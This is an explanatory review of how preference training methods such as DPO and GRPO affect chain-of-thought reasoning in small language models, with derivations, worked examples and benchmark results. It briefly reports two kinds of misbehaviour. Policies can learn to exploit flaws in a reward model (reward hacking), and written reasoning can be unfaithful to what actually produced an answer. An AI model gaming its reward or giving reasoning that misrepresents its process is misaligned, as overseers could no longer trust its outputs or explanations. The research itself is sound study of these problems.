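# How chain-of-thought reasoning changes when small language models are optimised with preference feedback

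## Small language models, step-by-step reasoning and preference feedback

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It generates an answer one token at a time by repeating this prediction. Developers train the model to set its parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities. The largest open models have a trillion parameters or more. Small language models, meaning those with up to about 9 billion, can run on consumer hardware, which makes them cheap to run and lets people keep their data on their own machines.

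Chain-of-thought prompting gets a small language model to write out the intermediate steps of a problem before its final answer. Preference feedback consists of judgements that one output is better than another, which developers use to train the model to produce outputs like the preferred ones. When developers combine the two, each judgement compares texts that contain both reasoning and an answer, so the training may improve the answer, the reasoning, both, or only the way the text reads.

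### Writing out the steps

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced the technique of placing examples with step-by-step working before the question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. An ordinary prompt would show only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt also shows the working: 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then works through the new question in the same way. Other researchers soon found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" often works without any examples, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it tends to help less than examples written for the task.

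The steps help because a model predicts each new word from the text so far, including its own output. Once it has written that two cans hold 6 balls, it can use the 6 to predict the sum. Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations on models with 137 and 540 billion parameters. In one test, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which gave it extra computation without any reasoning. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both methods scored about the same as ordinary prompting, so the gain seems to come from the steps' content and their place before the answer.

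Most measurements use mathematics problems with known answers. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics competition problems. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder contest for strong secondary-school students, with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each question is worth almost 7 percentage points on a single AIME paper, so small differences in score mean little.

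### Why small models need the steps and get them wrong

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought reasoning improved accuracy only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains that lowered their accuracy. That threshold has since fallen as developers have learned to fine-tune models for this kind of reasoning.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much current models gain from writing out their reasoning. Many models did so even when asked for only the answer, so the researchers began the answer for them and cut the reply off after at most 16 tokens, a few words. The table shows two models from one release, with the larger included only for comparison. The MATH-500 figures cover the 398 problems with numerical answers.

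| Model | GSM8K, no steps | GSM8K, with steps | MATH-500, no steps | MATH-500, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (8.9 billion parameters) | 23.9% | 93.2% | 22.1% | 81.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 (675 billion parameters) | 55.5% | 96.4% | 43.9% | 90.4% |

Without steps, the small model solved at most about half as many problems as the large one. With steps, it came within about 3 points on GSM8K and 9 on MATH-500. But small models do not always gain more than large ones. Ariel and colleagues also looked at eight series whose models differ only in size, and the gain from written steps rose with size in three series on GSM8K and four on MATH-500. Small models do now usually gain from the steps, since on each benchmark the smallest model lost accuracy in no more than three of the eight series.

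Even when reasoning step by step, Ministral 3 8B gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as the larger model in the same family on both benchmarks. This is partly because errors accumulate. If each of eight steps has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, all eight will be correct 92% of the time. If each has a 97% chance, that drops to 78%.

Small models are also bad at recovering from a mistake. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first few steps of a GSM8K solution and asked them to finish it. When those steps contained a false calculation, such as 9 × 4 = 15, small models lost 50 to 60% of their accuracy, and the loss shrank steeply as model size increased. When the steps contained irrelevant but true remarks instead, even the smallest models lost no more than 6%.

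A correct answer does not guarantee correct steps either. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, gives the example of a model that is asked for 15% of 80, says it will multiply by 0.2, and then writes 80 × 0.2 = 12. Both steps are wrong, but 12 is the correct answer. Advani had three AI judges score each step written by three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found flawed reasoning behind 44 to 63% of the correct GSM8K answers, depending on the model. The standard was strict, since a solution counted as flawed if its steps averaged below 0.8 out of 1, so one wrong step in four was enough. The judges agreed with one another fairly well, but far from completely. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct solutions by a 137-billion-parameter model themselves and found only two with unsound reasoning. The two studies applied different standards, so the gap between their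 figures is probably larger than the real difference between the models.

Prompting alone did not repair these flaws. When Advani asked the models to critique their own work or verify each step, reasoning quality fell in 78% of conditions. The models removed some calculation errors but added invented facts and invalid inferences. This is one reason to look for corrective feedback from outside the model.

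### A prompted model as a policy

Training a model to reason usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example outputs. As Hao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Large Reasoning Models*, SFT keeps the next-token objective of the original training but generally counts only the model's errors in predicting the answer, not the question. If the examples contain worked solutions, the model learns to write worked solutions. Developers often obtain these solutions from a larger model. However, SFT never shows the model which outputs to avoid.

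Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, fills that gap. It needs a description of the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the standard version:

- The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far.
- The action is the choice of the next token. Adding it to the text gives the next state.
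- The episode is one complete solution, which stops at a special end token.
- The reward is zero at every token except the last, where the whole solution receives its score.

The probability of a complete solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. To make a solution more likely, training has to raise some of those token probabilities.

The late reward is a particular problem for reasoning because a 200-token solution gets a single number, which doesn't show which steps contributed to it. A solution that reaches the right answer by luck can therefore reinforce a bad step along with the good ones. One remedy is to score every step with a process reward model. This needs a label for each step, and Hao and colleagues describe human labelling at that level of detail as too expensive to sustain. Researchers have instead used stronger models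 to label the steps, or sampled many continuations from a step and counted how many reach a correct answer.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Suppose a shop sells pencils in boxes of 12, at $4 a box. A customer buys three boxes and gets $2 off the total. What does the customer pay? The answer is $10. Here are two solutions that a small model might write:

- Solution A: 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 − 2 = 9. The customer pays $9.
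- Solution B: 12 pencils − 2 = 10. The customer pays $10.

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. For example, a pair could contain one solution with a sound method but an arithmetic error, and another that reaches the right answer through an invalid step, such as subtracting a number of dollars from a number of pencils.

Whether A or B is marked as better depends on who or what compares them. A person who reads the steps may well prefer A, since its author understood the problem. An AI judge, which is another language model told to compare the two, could choose either, depending on its instructions. A rule based only on final answers always selects B. All three kinds of label are in use. Human labels came first and are the slowest to collect. AI judges are cheaper and need not be large. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning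 from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) used an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on about 700,000 preference pairs, in place of human labellers. Checking final answers costs almost nothing when the correct answers are already known.

Pairs cover only the outputs that somebody has compared. To score new ones, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. They commonly start from a language model that has been through SFT and replace its last layer, the one that predicts tokens, with one that produces a single score. The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices:

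P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two outputs. If a reward model scores Solution A at 2.0 and Solution B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a labeller will choose A. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability.

Training adjusts the scores to fit the labellers' choices. *HPS* (2025) gives the usual loss, which training minimises, as −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training raises B's score and lowers A's. This one pair therefore teaches the reward model to score a meaningless step with the right number above a sensible method with the wrong number.

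Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead sample new solutions and make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

### Preference feedback and verifiable reward

Mathematics offers a more direct signal, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) write the objective that uses this reward next to the one that uses a reward model's score. Both maximise the average reward of the outputs that the policy samples.

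A check needs a known answer, so it cannot score an essay plan or a letter of advice, whereas a reward model can. A check also treats all correct solutions alike, while a reward model can rank a clear one above a muddled one. However, a reward model only estimates what labellers want, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking.

Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference training mainly targets style and hard-to-measure human preferences, with a smaller gain in capability, while training with verifiable rewards improves performance in domains where a program can check the result.

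Preference pairs labelled by answer correctness share features with both sides of that division. The label comes from an answer check, as a verifiable reward does, but the policy learns from a comparison between two complete solutions, as it would from a human preference. The method needs at least one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, so problems that the model always or never solves yield no pairs. Because the label covers the whole text, the rule marks every line of Solution B as preferred, including the one that subtracts dollars from pencils. Readers therefore learn little about a study of mathematical reasoning from the phrase "preference training" unless they know where the preferences came from.

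### Three things that training can change

Answer accuracy is the share of problems whose final answer is correct, regardless of the steps. Step validity is whether each written step is true and follows from the problem and the steps before it. The two measures rank the pencil solutions in opposite order, because A has the wrong answer but one valid step out of two, while B has the right answer but no valid steps.

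Faithfulness is whether the written steps reflect what determined the model's answer. A model whose training data included the pencil problem might simply recall the 10 and still write 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 − 2 = 10. Every step would be valid and the answer correct, but the steps would have played no part in producing it. Nobody could detect this from the text, either by checking the answer or by reading the steps carefully.

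Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the classifier for a 671-billion-parameter model was highly accurate almost from the start, while the written reasoning still treated the answer as undecided. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the classifier began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This suggests that on easy questions a small model may be more likely than a large one to need the steps it writes. The trend was not smooth, since results for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were similar. The experiment also compared only finished models and did not test how preference training changes them.

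## How preference training changes the probability of a chain of thought

A solution's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Preference training raises this sum for some solutions and lowers it for others. PPO, GRPO and DPO share one objective, but they differ in which solutions they compare and how they distribute feedback across tokens.

### The objective and its solution

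Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete output with its reasoning and answer, and r(x, y) is its reward. E is the average over outputs sampled from the policy π. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually after SFT. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the same outputs. It is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities, and it grows as π concentrates on outputs that were rare under π_ref. β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

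The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately, and preserves some variety in them. Without the penalty, a policy can degenerate into producing gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*).

The objective has an exact solution:

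π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. π* is the best policy because the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference policy gives two solutions the same probability, and the reward for one is 1 point higher. With β = 10, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward solution only 1.1 times as likely as the other. With β = 1 the ratio is 2.7, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. The optimal policy therefore stays close to the reference policy when β is large and is determined almost entirely by the reward when β is small.

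The formula also shows that the reward scales the reference policy's existing probabilities. If one solution is a million times less likely than another under the reference policy, its reward must be 13.8 × β higher for the two to become equally likely. A solution with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, whatever its reward.

Some recent methods drop the KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a mathematics stage that rewards only correct answers and has no KL penalty, to encourage exploration. Omitting the penalty is easier to justify with an answer check than with a reward model, because the check does not become less accurate as the policy drifts.

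Nobody can compute the optimal policy directly, because Z(x) sums over every text the model could write. GRPO and PPO approximate the policy by sampling. DPO rearranges the formula so that Z(x) cancels out.

### GRPO step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. One round of training works like this:

1. The policy writes several solutions to the same problem. The *DeepSeekMath* team used 64.
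2. A reward model or an answer check scores each solution.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score. The result is the solution's advantage.
4. An update raises the probability of every token in the solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

If four solutions score 2, 1, 0 and 1, the mean is 1 and the advantages are 1, 0, −1 and 0. The update makes the first solution more likely and the third less likely, while the two average ones contribute nothing. Only the differences between the scores matter, which suits a reward model trained on comparisons.

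The original algorithm also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which turns the advantages of 1 and −1 into 1.41 and −1.41. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) leaves out that division, as does the example above. The KL penalty and clipping both limit each update. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction since sampling.

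When solutions are scored by checking their answers, every score is 0 or 1. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that GRPO then amounts to preference training between a group of correct solutions and a group of incorrect ones. If a share p of the solutions is correct, the original GRPO formula gives each correct one an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each incorrect one −√(p/(1 − p)). When only one solution in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each incorrect solution is −0.38, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If the policy always or never solves a problem, every advantage is zero, so the problem is as useless here as it is for preference pairs.

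### Assigning credit to steps

Every token of a solution receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a false step in the solution that scored 2 as strongly as the sound steps. In the solution that scored 0, training makes any sound steps less likely along with the mistake.

Some of this averages out over many groups. If a false step appears equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring solutions, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. Training makes a false step less likely overall only if the step tends to appear in lower-scoring solutions. A false step that tends to appear in higher-scoring solutions becomes more likely, because training favours steps associated with reward whether or not they are valid.

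PPO can, in principle, distinguish between steps. The version in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) uses a learned value function, which here predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. In the simplest case, a token's advantage is the change in this prediction when the token is added, plus any reward received at that point. If the prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.2 over an incorrect step, the advantages of that step's tokens sum to about −0.5, even if later steps correct the error.

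This method depends on how accurate the value function's predictions are. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the value function is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, which adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to make accurate at every token, because usually only the last token receives a reward. GRPO avoids the extra model but gives every token in a response the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant in which a process reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones.

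### Deriving DPO

DPO needs neither a value function nor a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the optimal policy and solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two outputs. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and it cancels. Putting the policy in training in the place of π* gives the DPO loss, where w marks the preferred output and l the rejected one:

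margin = β · log[π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β · log[π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)]

loss = −log sigmoid(margin)

The DPO loss is the usual loss for a reward model, except that it replaces each output's score with β times the change in the output's log-probability. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. It is high if the output has become much more likely than it was under the reference policy.

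The gradient shows what one update does:

gradient of the loss = −β · sigmoid(−margin) · [gradient of log π(w|x) − gradient of log π(l|x)]

Gradient descent raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected output, with equal weight on each. The size of both updates is scaled by sigmoid(−margin), which starts at 0.5 because the policy and the reference policy are identical. This factor rises if the policy comes to rank the pair incorrectly, and shrinks towards zero as the correct margin grows. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, removing it could cause the model to degenerate.

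Neither DPO nor GRPO identifies which step of a rejected solution was wrong, but DPO's use of pairs can narrow where the feedback applies. If two solutions open with exactly the same words, the log-probabilities of those words appear in both halves of the margin and cancel. If a pair shares its first four steps and then diverges, the feedback therefore applies only to the fifth step and what follows.

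### How a preferred solution can become less likely

Training pushes the log-probability of the preferred solution up and that of the rejected one down with equal force, but the resulting changes can differ in size and can even go in the same direction. For example, with β = 0.1, the margin starts at 0 and the loss at 0.693. If, after some updates, the log-probability of the preferred solution has fallen by 1 and that of the rejected one by 8, the margin is 0.1 × (−1 + 8) = 0.7 and the loss is 0.403. The loss has improved even though the preferred solution is only 37% as likely as it was before training. The loss would be the same if the preferred log-probability had risen by 7 and the rejected one had not changed.

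Since the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, any probability these two solutions lose must go to other outputs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the probability moves to outputs as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained models on a single prompt with one-word responses. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. In a more realistic test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses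 in the pair were refusals, so training was lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another.

This happens because of how a model computes probabilities. It turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary also has a vector. The more closely a token's vector aligns with the hidden embedding, the more likely the token is. To favour "No" over "Never", the update moves the hidden embedding along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". This subtraction largely cancels what the two words have in common, including much of their negative meaning. The remaining direction may align better with "Yes" than with "No".

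For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden embeddings of the two responses in each pair. They sorted a general chat dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher similarity and gained probability in the least similar groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect. Overlapping words are therefore not harmful in themselves, and the effect depends on how similar the two responses are inside the model.

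Two attempts at a mathematics problem are often similar in both ways. They use the same quantities, name the same method and may differ in only one line. Such pairs are good for assigning credit, because the feedback falls where the solutions diverge, but the theory also predicts displacement for them. *ChainPrune* (2026) describes a related problem with long chains of thought. Reasoning performance declined when DPO trained models to prefer the shorter of two chains, and the paper attributes this to the log-probabilities of both chains moving up or down together. This fits another observation by Razin and colleagues, that the rejected response is often longer than the preferred one in pairs with high similarity scores.

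Displacement is also riskier in mathematics than in conversation. A casual question has many acceptable replies, so the probability that one loses has a good chance of moving to another. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that only a few responses to a reasoning problem are correct. But a fall in the probability of one correct solution does not prove that accuracy fell. The policy may have moved to a differently worded solution that is also correct, so accuracy has to be measured by testing the answers.

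GRPO has a milder form of the problem. Deng and colleagues took models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, sampled eight solutions per problem, applied a single update and measured how the log-probability of the correct solutions changed. For many problems it barely rose, and for some it fell. The affected problems tended to have incorrect solutions that were nearly right. One problem was to count the odd primes below 30. The incorrect solution used the right method and listed the primes correctly, but left out 29 when combining the lists, so it gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised the whole solution, including the tokens for "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which the correct solution also needed.

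Removing every penalty on incorrect solutions made the correct ones much more likely in most cases, but it lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%, so incorrect solutions carry useful information. Deng and colleagues instead removed or reduced the penalty only on the tokens where it most lowered the probability of correct solutions. This raised the same model's average to 41.9%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 33.9% to 36.3%. The evidence for the larger gain is thin because all of the gain comes from one contest benchmark with 40 questions, on which the model solved five more, while its score on MATH-500 fell by a point.

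### Adding a likelihood term

A more direct remedy is to reward the policy for keeping the preferred solution likely. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added a second term to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss − α · log π(w|x) / length of w

The extra term is the SFT loss on the preferred solution, averaged over its tokens. In the example above, this term increases when the preferred solution's log-probability falls, even if the rejected solution's falls further.

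The relative strength of the DPO and likelihood terms depends on the settings. With β = 0.1, the DPO term initially contributes an upward gradient of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 on the log-probability of the preferred response. With α = 1 and a 100-token solution, the likelihood term adds 1/100 = 0.01. The DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows and falls to 0.01 at a margin of about 2.2, beyond which the likelihood term is stronger. For a 1,000-token chain of thought, the likelihood term adds only 0.001.

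Pang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-70B-Chat, which is far larger than a small model. For each GSM8K problem, they sampled 30 solutions and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.8% after one round of plain DPO, or to 73.1% after one round of DPO with the likelihood term. The log-probability of the preferred solutions fell during plain DPO and rose when the term was included. SFT on the preferred solutions, which uses the likelihood term alone, reached only 65.2% and raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the preferred ones.

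The likelihood term does not help everywhere. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on general chat preferences scored 9.37 and 16.77 on two measures of alignment after plain DPO, but only 4.25 and 8.45 with the term added. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that the term prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% least similar pairs raised refusals more. The case for the term is therefore strongest in its original setting, which is training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions that the developers collected beforehand.

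### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

DPO can train offline, on pairs collected in advance. This takes less compute than generating new pairs during training, but the pairs become outdated as the policy changes. In the worked example, the rejected solution has become about 3,000 times less likely, so the policy will hardly ever write it again, yet the update still pushes its probability down two-thirds as strongly as at the start. Meanwhile, the policy may have started making new mistakes that appear in none of the pairs. On-policy data avoids this problem because the solutions come from the current policy.

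In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the difference with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sampled solutions to mathematics problems, checked the answers, and for DPO paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. The offline version took all solutions from the model as it was before training, while the online version took them from the latest policy at every update. Two semi-online versions refreshed the generating model every 10 or 100 updates. The table gives average accuracy over 50 solutions per problem, with standard errors in brackets. The NuminaMath column covers held-out problems from the collection used for training.

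| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% (1.6) | 33.9% (0.6) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% (1.6) | 36.4% (0.6) |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% (1.2) | 39.3% (0.4) |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% (1.1) | 39.4% (0.5) |
| Online DPO | 58.7% (1.2) | 39.6% (0.5) |
| Online GRPO | 58.1% (1.3) | 38.8% (0.5) |

On both benchmarks, offline DPO achieved less than 60% of the gain of online DPO, while the online and semi-online methods were too close to rank. Fresh data therefore mattered far more than the choice between DPO and GRPO, although solutions up to 100 updates old worked as well as new ones. The pattern also held for open-ended requests, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model replaced the answer check. On AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's replies with a baseline model's, the win rate was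 53.2% after offline DPO and 83.1% after online DPO. All of these results come from one starting model.

Fresh samples also seem to reduce displacement. Lanchantin and colleagues added the likelihood term to their online and semi-online runs and saw no benefit, which they attribute to the preferred solutions not losing much probability. Deng and colleagues also used fresh samples in their GRPO experiments, but displacement persisted for some questions. The two findings are compatible because the first describes the trend over a whole training run and the second describes the effect of a single update on a single problem.

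Online training has its own instabilities. In the mathematics runs, the policy's next-token probabilities became concentrated on fewer and fewer options, with both GRPO and DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues added a bonus for variety to counteract this, but could not keep the variety stable. A policy that writes nearly the same solution every time also produces fewer groups with both correct and incorrect answers, so it has less to learn from. The online DPO runs were also more likely to collapse into very short responses when the reference policy stayed frozen at the starting model. Updating the reference policy along with the model that wrote the solutions reduced that risk, but the KL penalty then no longer ties the policy to the starting model.

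## Training on preferred and rejected solutions: effects on answer accuracy

When both outputs in a preference pair contain a full chain of thought, training favours whatever distinguishes the preferred output from the rejected one. This may be a correct calculation, a sound last step, a longer chain or the style of a stronger model. Researchers have built pairs around each of these differences, and most have measured the effect by answer accuracy. Accuracy usually rises by a few percentage points, often on top of larger gains from supervised fine-tuning.

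### Correct steps against corrupted ones

The easiest way to obtain a rejected step is to corrupt a correct one. In early work, *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) did this with the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, splitting their worked solutions into about 34,000 steps. Each prompt contained the question and the steps so far, and the preferred output was the correct next step. The rejected output was the same step with its digits replaced by random ones, so "2 cans of 3 make 6" might become "7 cans of 1 make 4". Steps without digits produced no pair.

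The study's main model, Falcon2-11B, is slightly too large to count as small here. SFT on the correct steps raised its GSM8K accuracy only from 54.7% to 55.4%. DPO then raised it to 58.9%, which is about 46 more of the 1,319 test problems. With three corrupted versions of each step, accuracy reached 59.3%. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions not used in this training, SFT lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 30.7%, but DPO raised it to 35.0%. On ARC, a set of science questions, accuracy stayed at about 76%. Mistral-7B, which is a small model, also improved on GSM8K, from a starting accuracy of 38.5%.

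Lahlou and colleagues also asked weaker models to write the rejected steps. Falcon2-11B reached 56.1% accuracy when trained with steps from Llama-7B, but only 53.7% with steps from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, which was below its accuracy before any training. Tripling the number of Gemma steps lowered accuracy further, to 51.4%. A weak model sometimes writes a valid step, so the researchers scrambled the digits in these steps too. Both kinds of rejected step therefore contained wrong numbers, but the weak models' steps also differed from the preferred ones in wording, which may be why they helped less. If wording alone is enough to distinguish the two outputs, DPO can widen the margin between them without improving the model's arithmetic.

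Random digits rarely resemble a mistake a model would make. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, instead used counterfactual chains, which reason coherently towards a different answer. GPT-3 wrote one correct chain and two counterfactual ones for each training question. One small model then learned to write chains through SFT and then DPO, while a second learned to answer the question from the chain.

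With two models of 770 million parameters, this system averaged 71.6% on four sets of commonsense and science questions, compared with 66.6% after SFT on correct chains. Without the DPO stage it averaged 69.7%, so DPO accounted for just under 2 of the 5 points. The larger contributions came from two extra losses for the answering model, which trained it to change its answer when the chain changed. The full method also beat SFT by about 4 points with Mistral-7B and 6 with Llama-2-7B, but Paul and colleagues removed the DPO stage only from the smallest version, so DPO's share of those gains is unknown.

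### Convincing but flawed solutions

A hard negative is a rejected output that closely resembles a good one. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, give the example of a problem in which John buys 4 notebooks at $3 each, gets 10% off the total and pays with a $20 bill. The preferred solution subtracts the discounted price of $10.80 from $20 and gives the change as $9.20. The rejected solution is correct through its fourth step, which works out the same $10.80, but its fifth step subtracts the original $12 instead and gives the change as $8.

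To find such solutions, Lu and colleagues wrote a verifier that compares each solution with a reference solution and scores six kinds of error:

- content that departs from the reference solution
- missing or redundant steps
- steps in the wrong order
- contradictions between steps
- errors in formulas or arithmetic
- a wrong final answer

The researchers started with about 600,000 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model. They discarded those that were almost perfect or hopelessly wrong and kept about 10,000 pairs whose rejected solution had a moderate total error and a clear structural or logical fault. During training, pairs with more informative errors counted for up to twice as much as the average pair. For comparison, they drew random pairs from the same pool, labelled them by final answer alone and weighted them equally.

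The table shows accuracy for three versions of Qwen2.5, all with 1.5 billion parameters. MATH is the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes.

| Starting model | MATH, before DPO | MATH, random pairs | MATH, hard negatives | GSM8K, before DPO | GSM8K, random pairs | GSM8K, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat model | 55.3% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| Chat model after SFT on mathematics | 65.2% | 64.1% | 67.1% | 76.3% | 77.1% | 80.1% |
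| Specialised mathematics model | 76.2% | 75.3% | 77.7% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

Random pairs raised GSM8K accuracy slightly but lowered MATH accuracy in all three models. Hard negatives raised both. Lu and colleagues attribute the losses on MATH to the labels. Some "correct" solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, like Solution B in the pencil problem, and some "incorrect" ones use a sound method but make a single mistake. They suggest that this affects MATH more because its solutions are longer and more varied.

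The experiment does not test that explanation directly, because the two sets of pairs differed in both selection and weighting. However, both sets came from the same pool of solutions by a larger model, so exposure to that model's reasoning cannot by itself explain the advantage of hard negatives. Accuracy also rose with near-identical pairs, even though these are the pairs for which the theory predicts likelihood displacement.

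*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) also reports a benefit from difficult comparisons. Mathstral-7B, a specialised mathematics model, went through several rounds of DPO on GSM8K, and the final model performed better when the rejected answers were harder to tell from correct ones. In a separate test on general requests, sampling at a lower temperature, which makes a model favour more likely tokens, produced harder rejected answers and a better model. At very low temperatures, however, the outputs became too similar to one another and performance fell.

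### Longer chains against shorter ones

In *Thinking Preference Optimization*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer the longer of two solutions to the same problem. The longer solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes long reasoning chains and frequently checks its work. The shorter, rejected solutions came from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Both solutions gave the same answer in 8,080 of the 10,080 pairs, so for most of the data the preference label did not reflect whether the answer was correct.

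Yang and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 long solutions, then applied DPO. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 55.3% to 57.4%, and the average solution grew from about 9,100 to 11,000 tokens. They report the accuracy gain as 8.6%, which is the mean of the relative changes on the five benchmarks. Most of that figure comes from AIME, where the model went from 6 to 8 correct answers out of 30, a relative gain of a third. The mean relative gain on the other four benchmarks was 2.3%.

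One example shows how a longer chain can help a model correct a mistake. The question was how many two-digit numbers divide both 100 and 150. The answer is three: 10, 25 and 50. Before DPO, the model found all three but excluded 10 as a single-digit number and answered 2. After DPO, it made a similar mistake, initially leaving out 25, but its longer chain included a second count by another method. The model found that the two counts disagreed and settled on 3.

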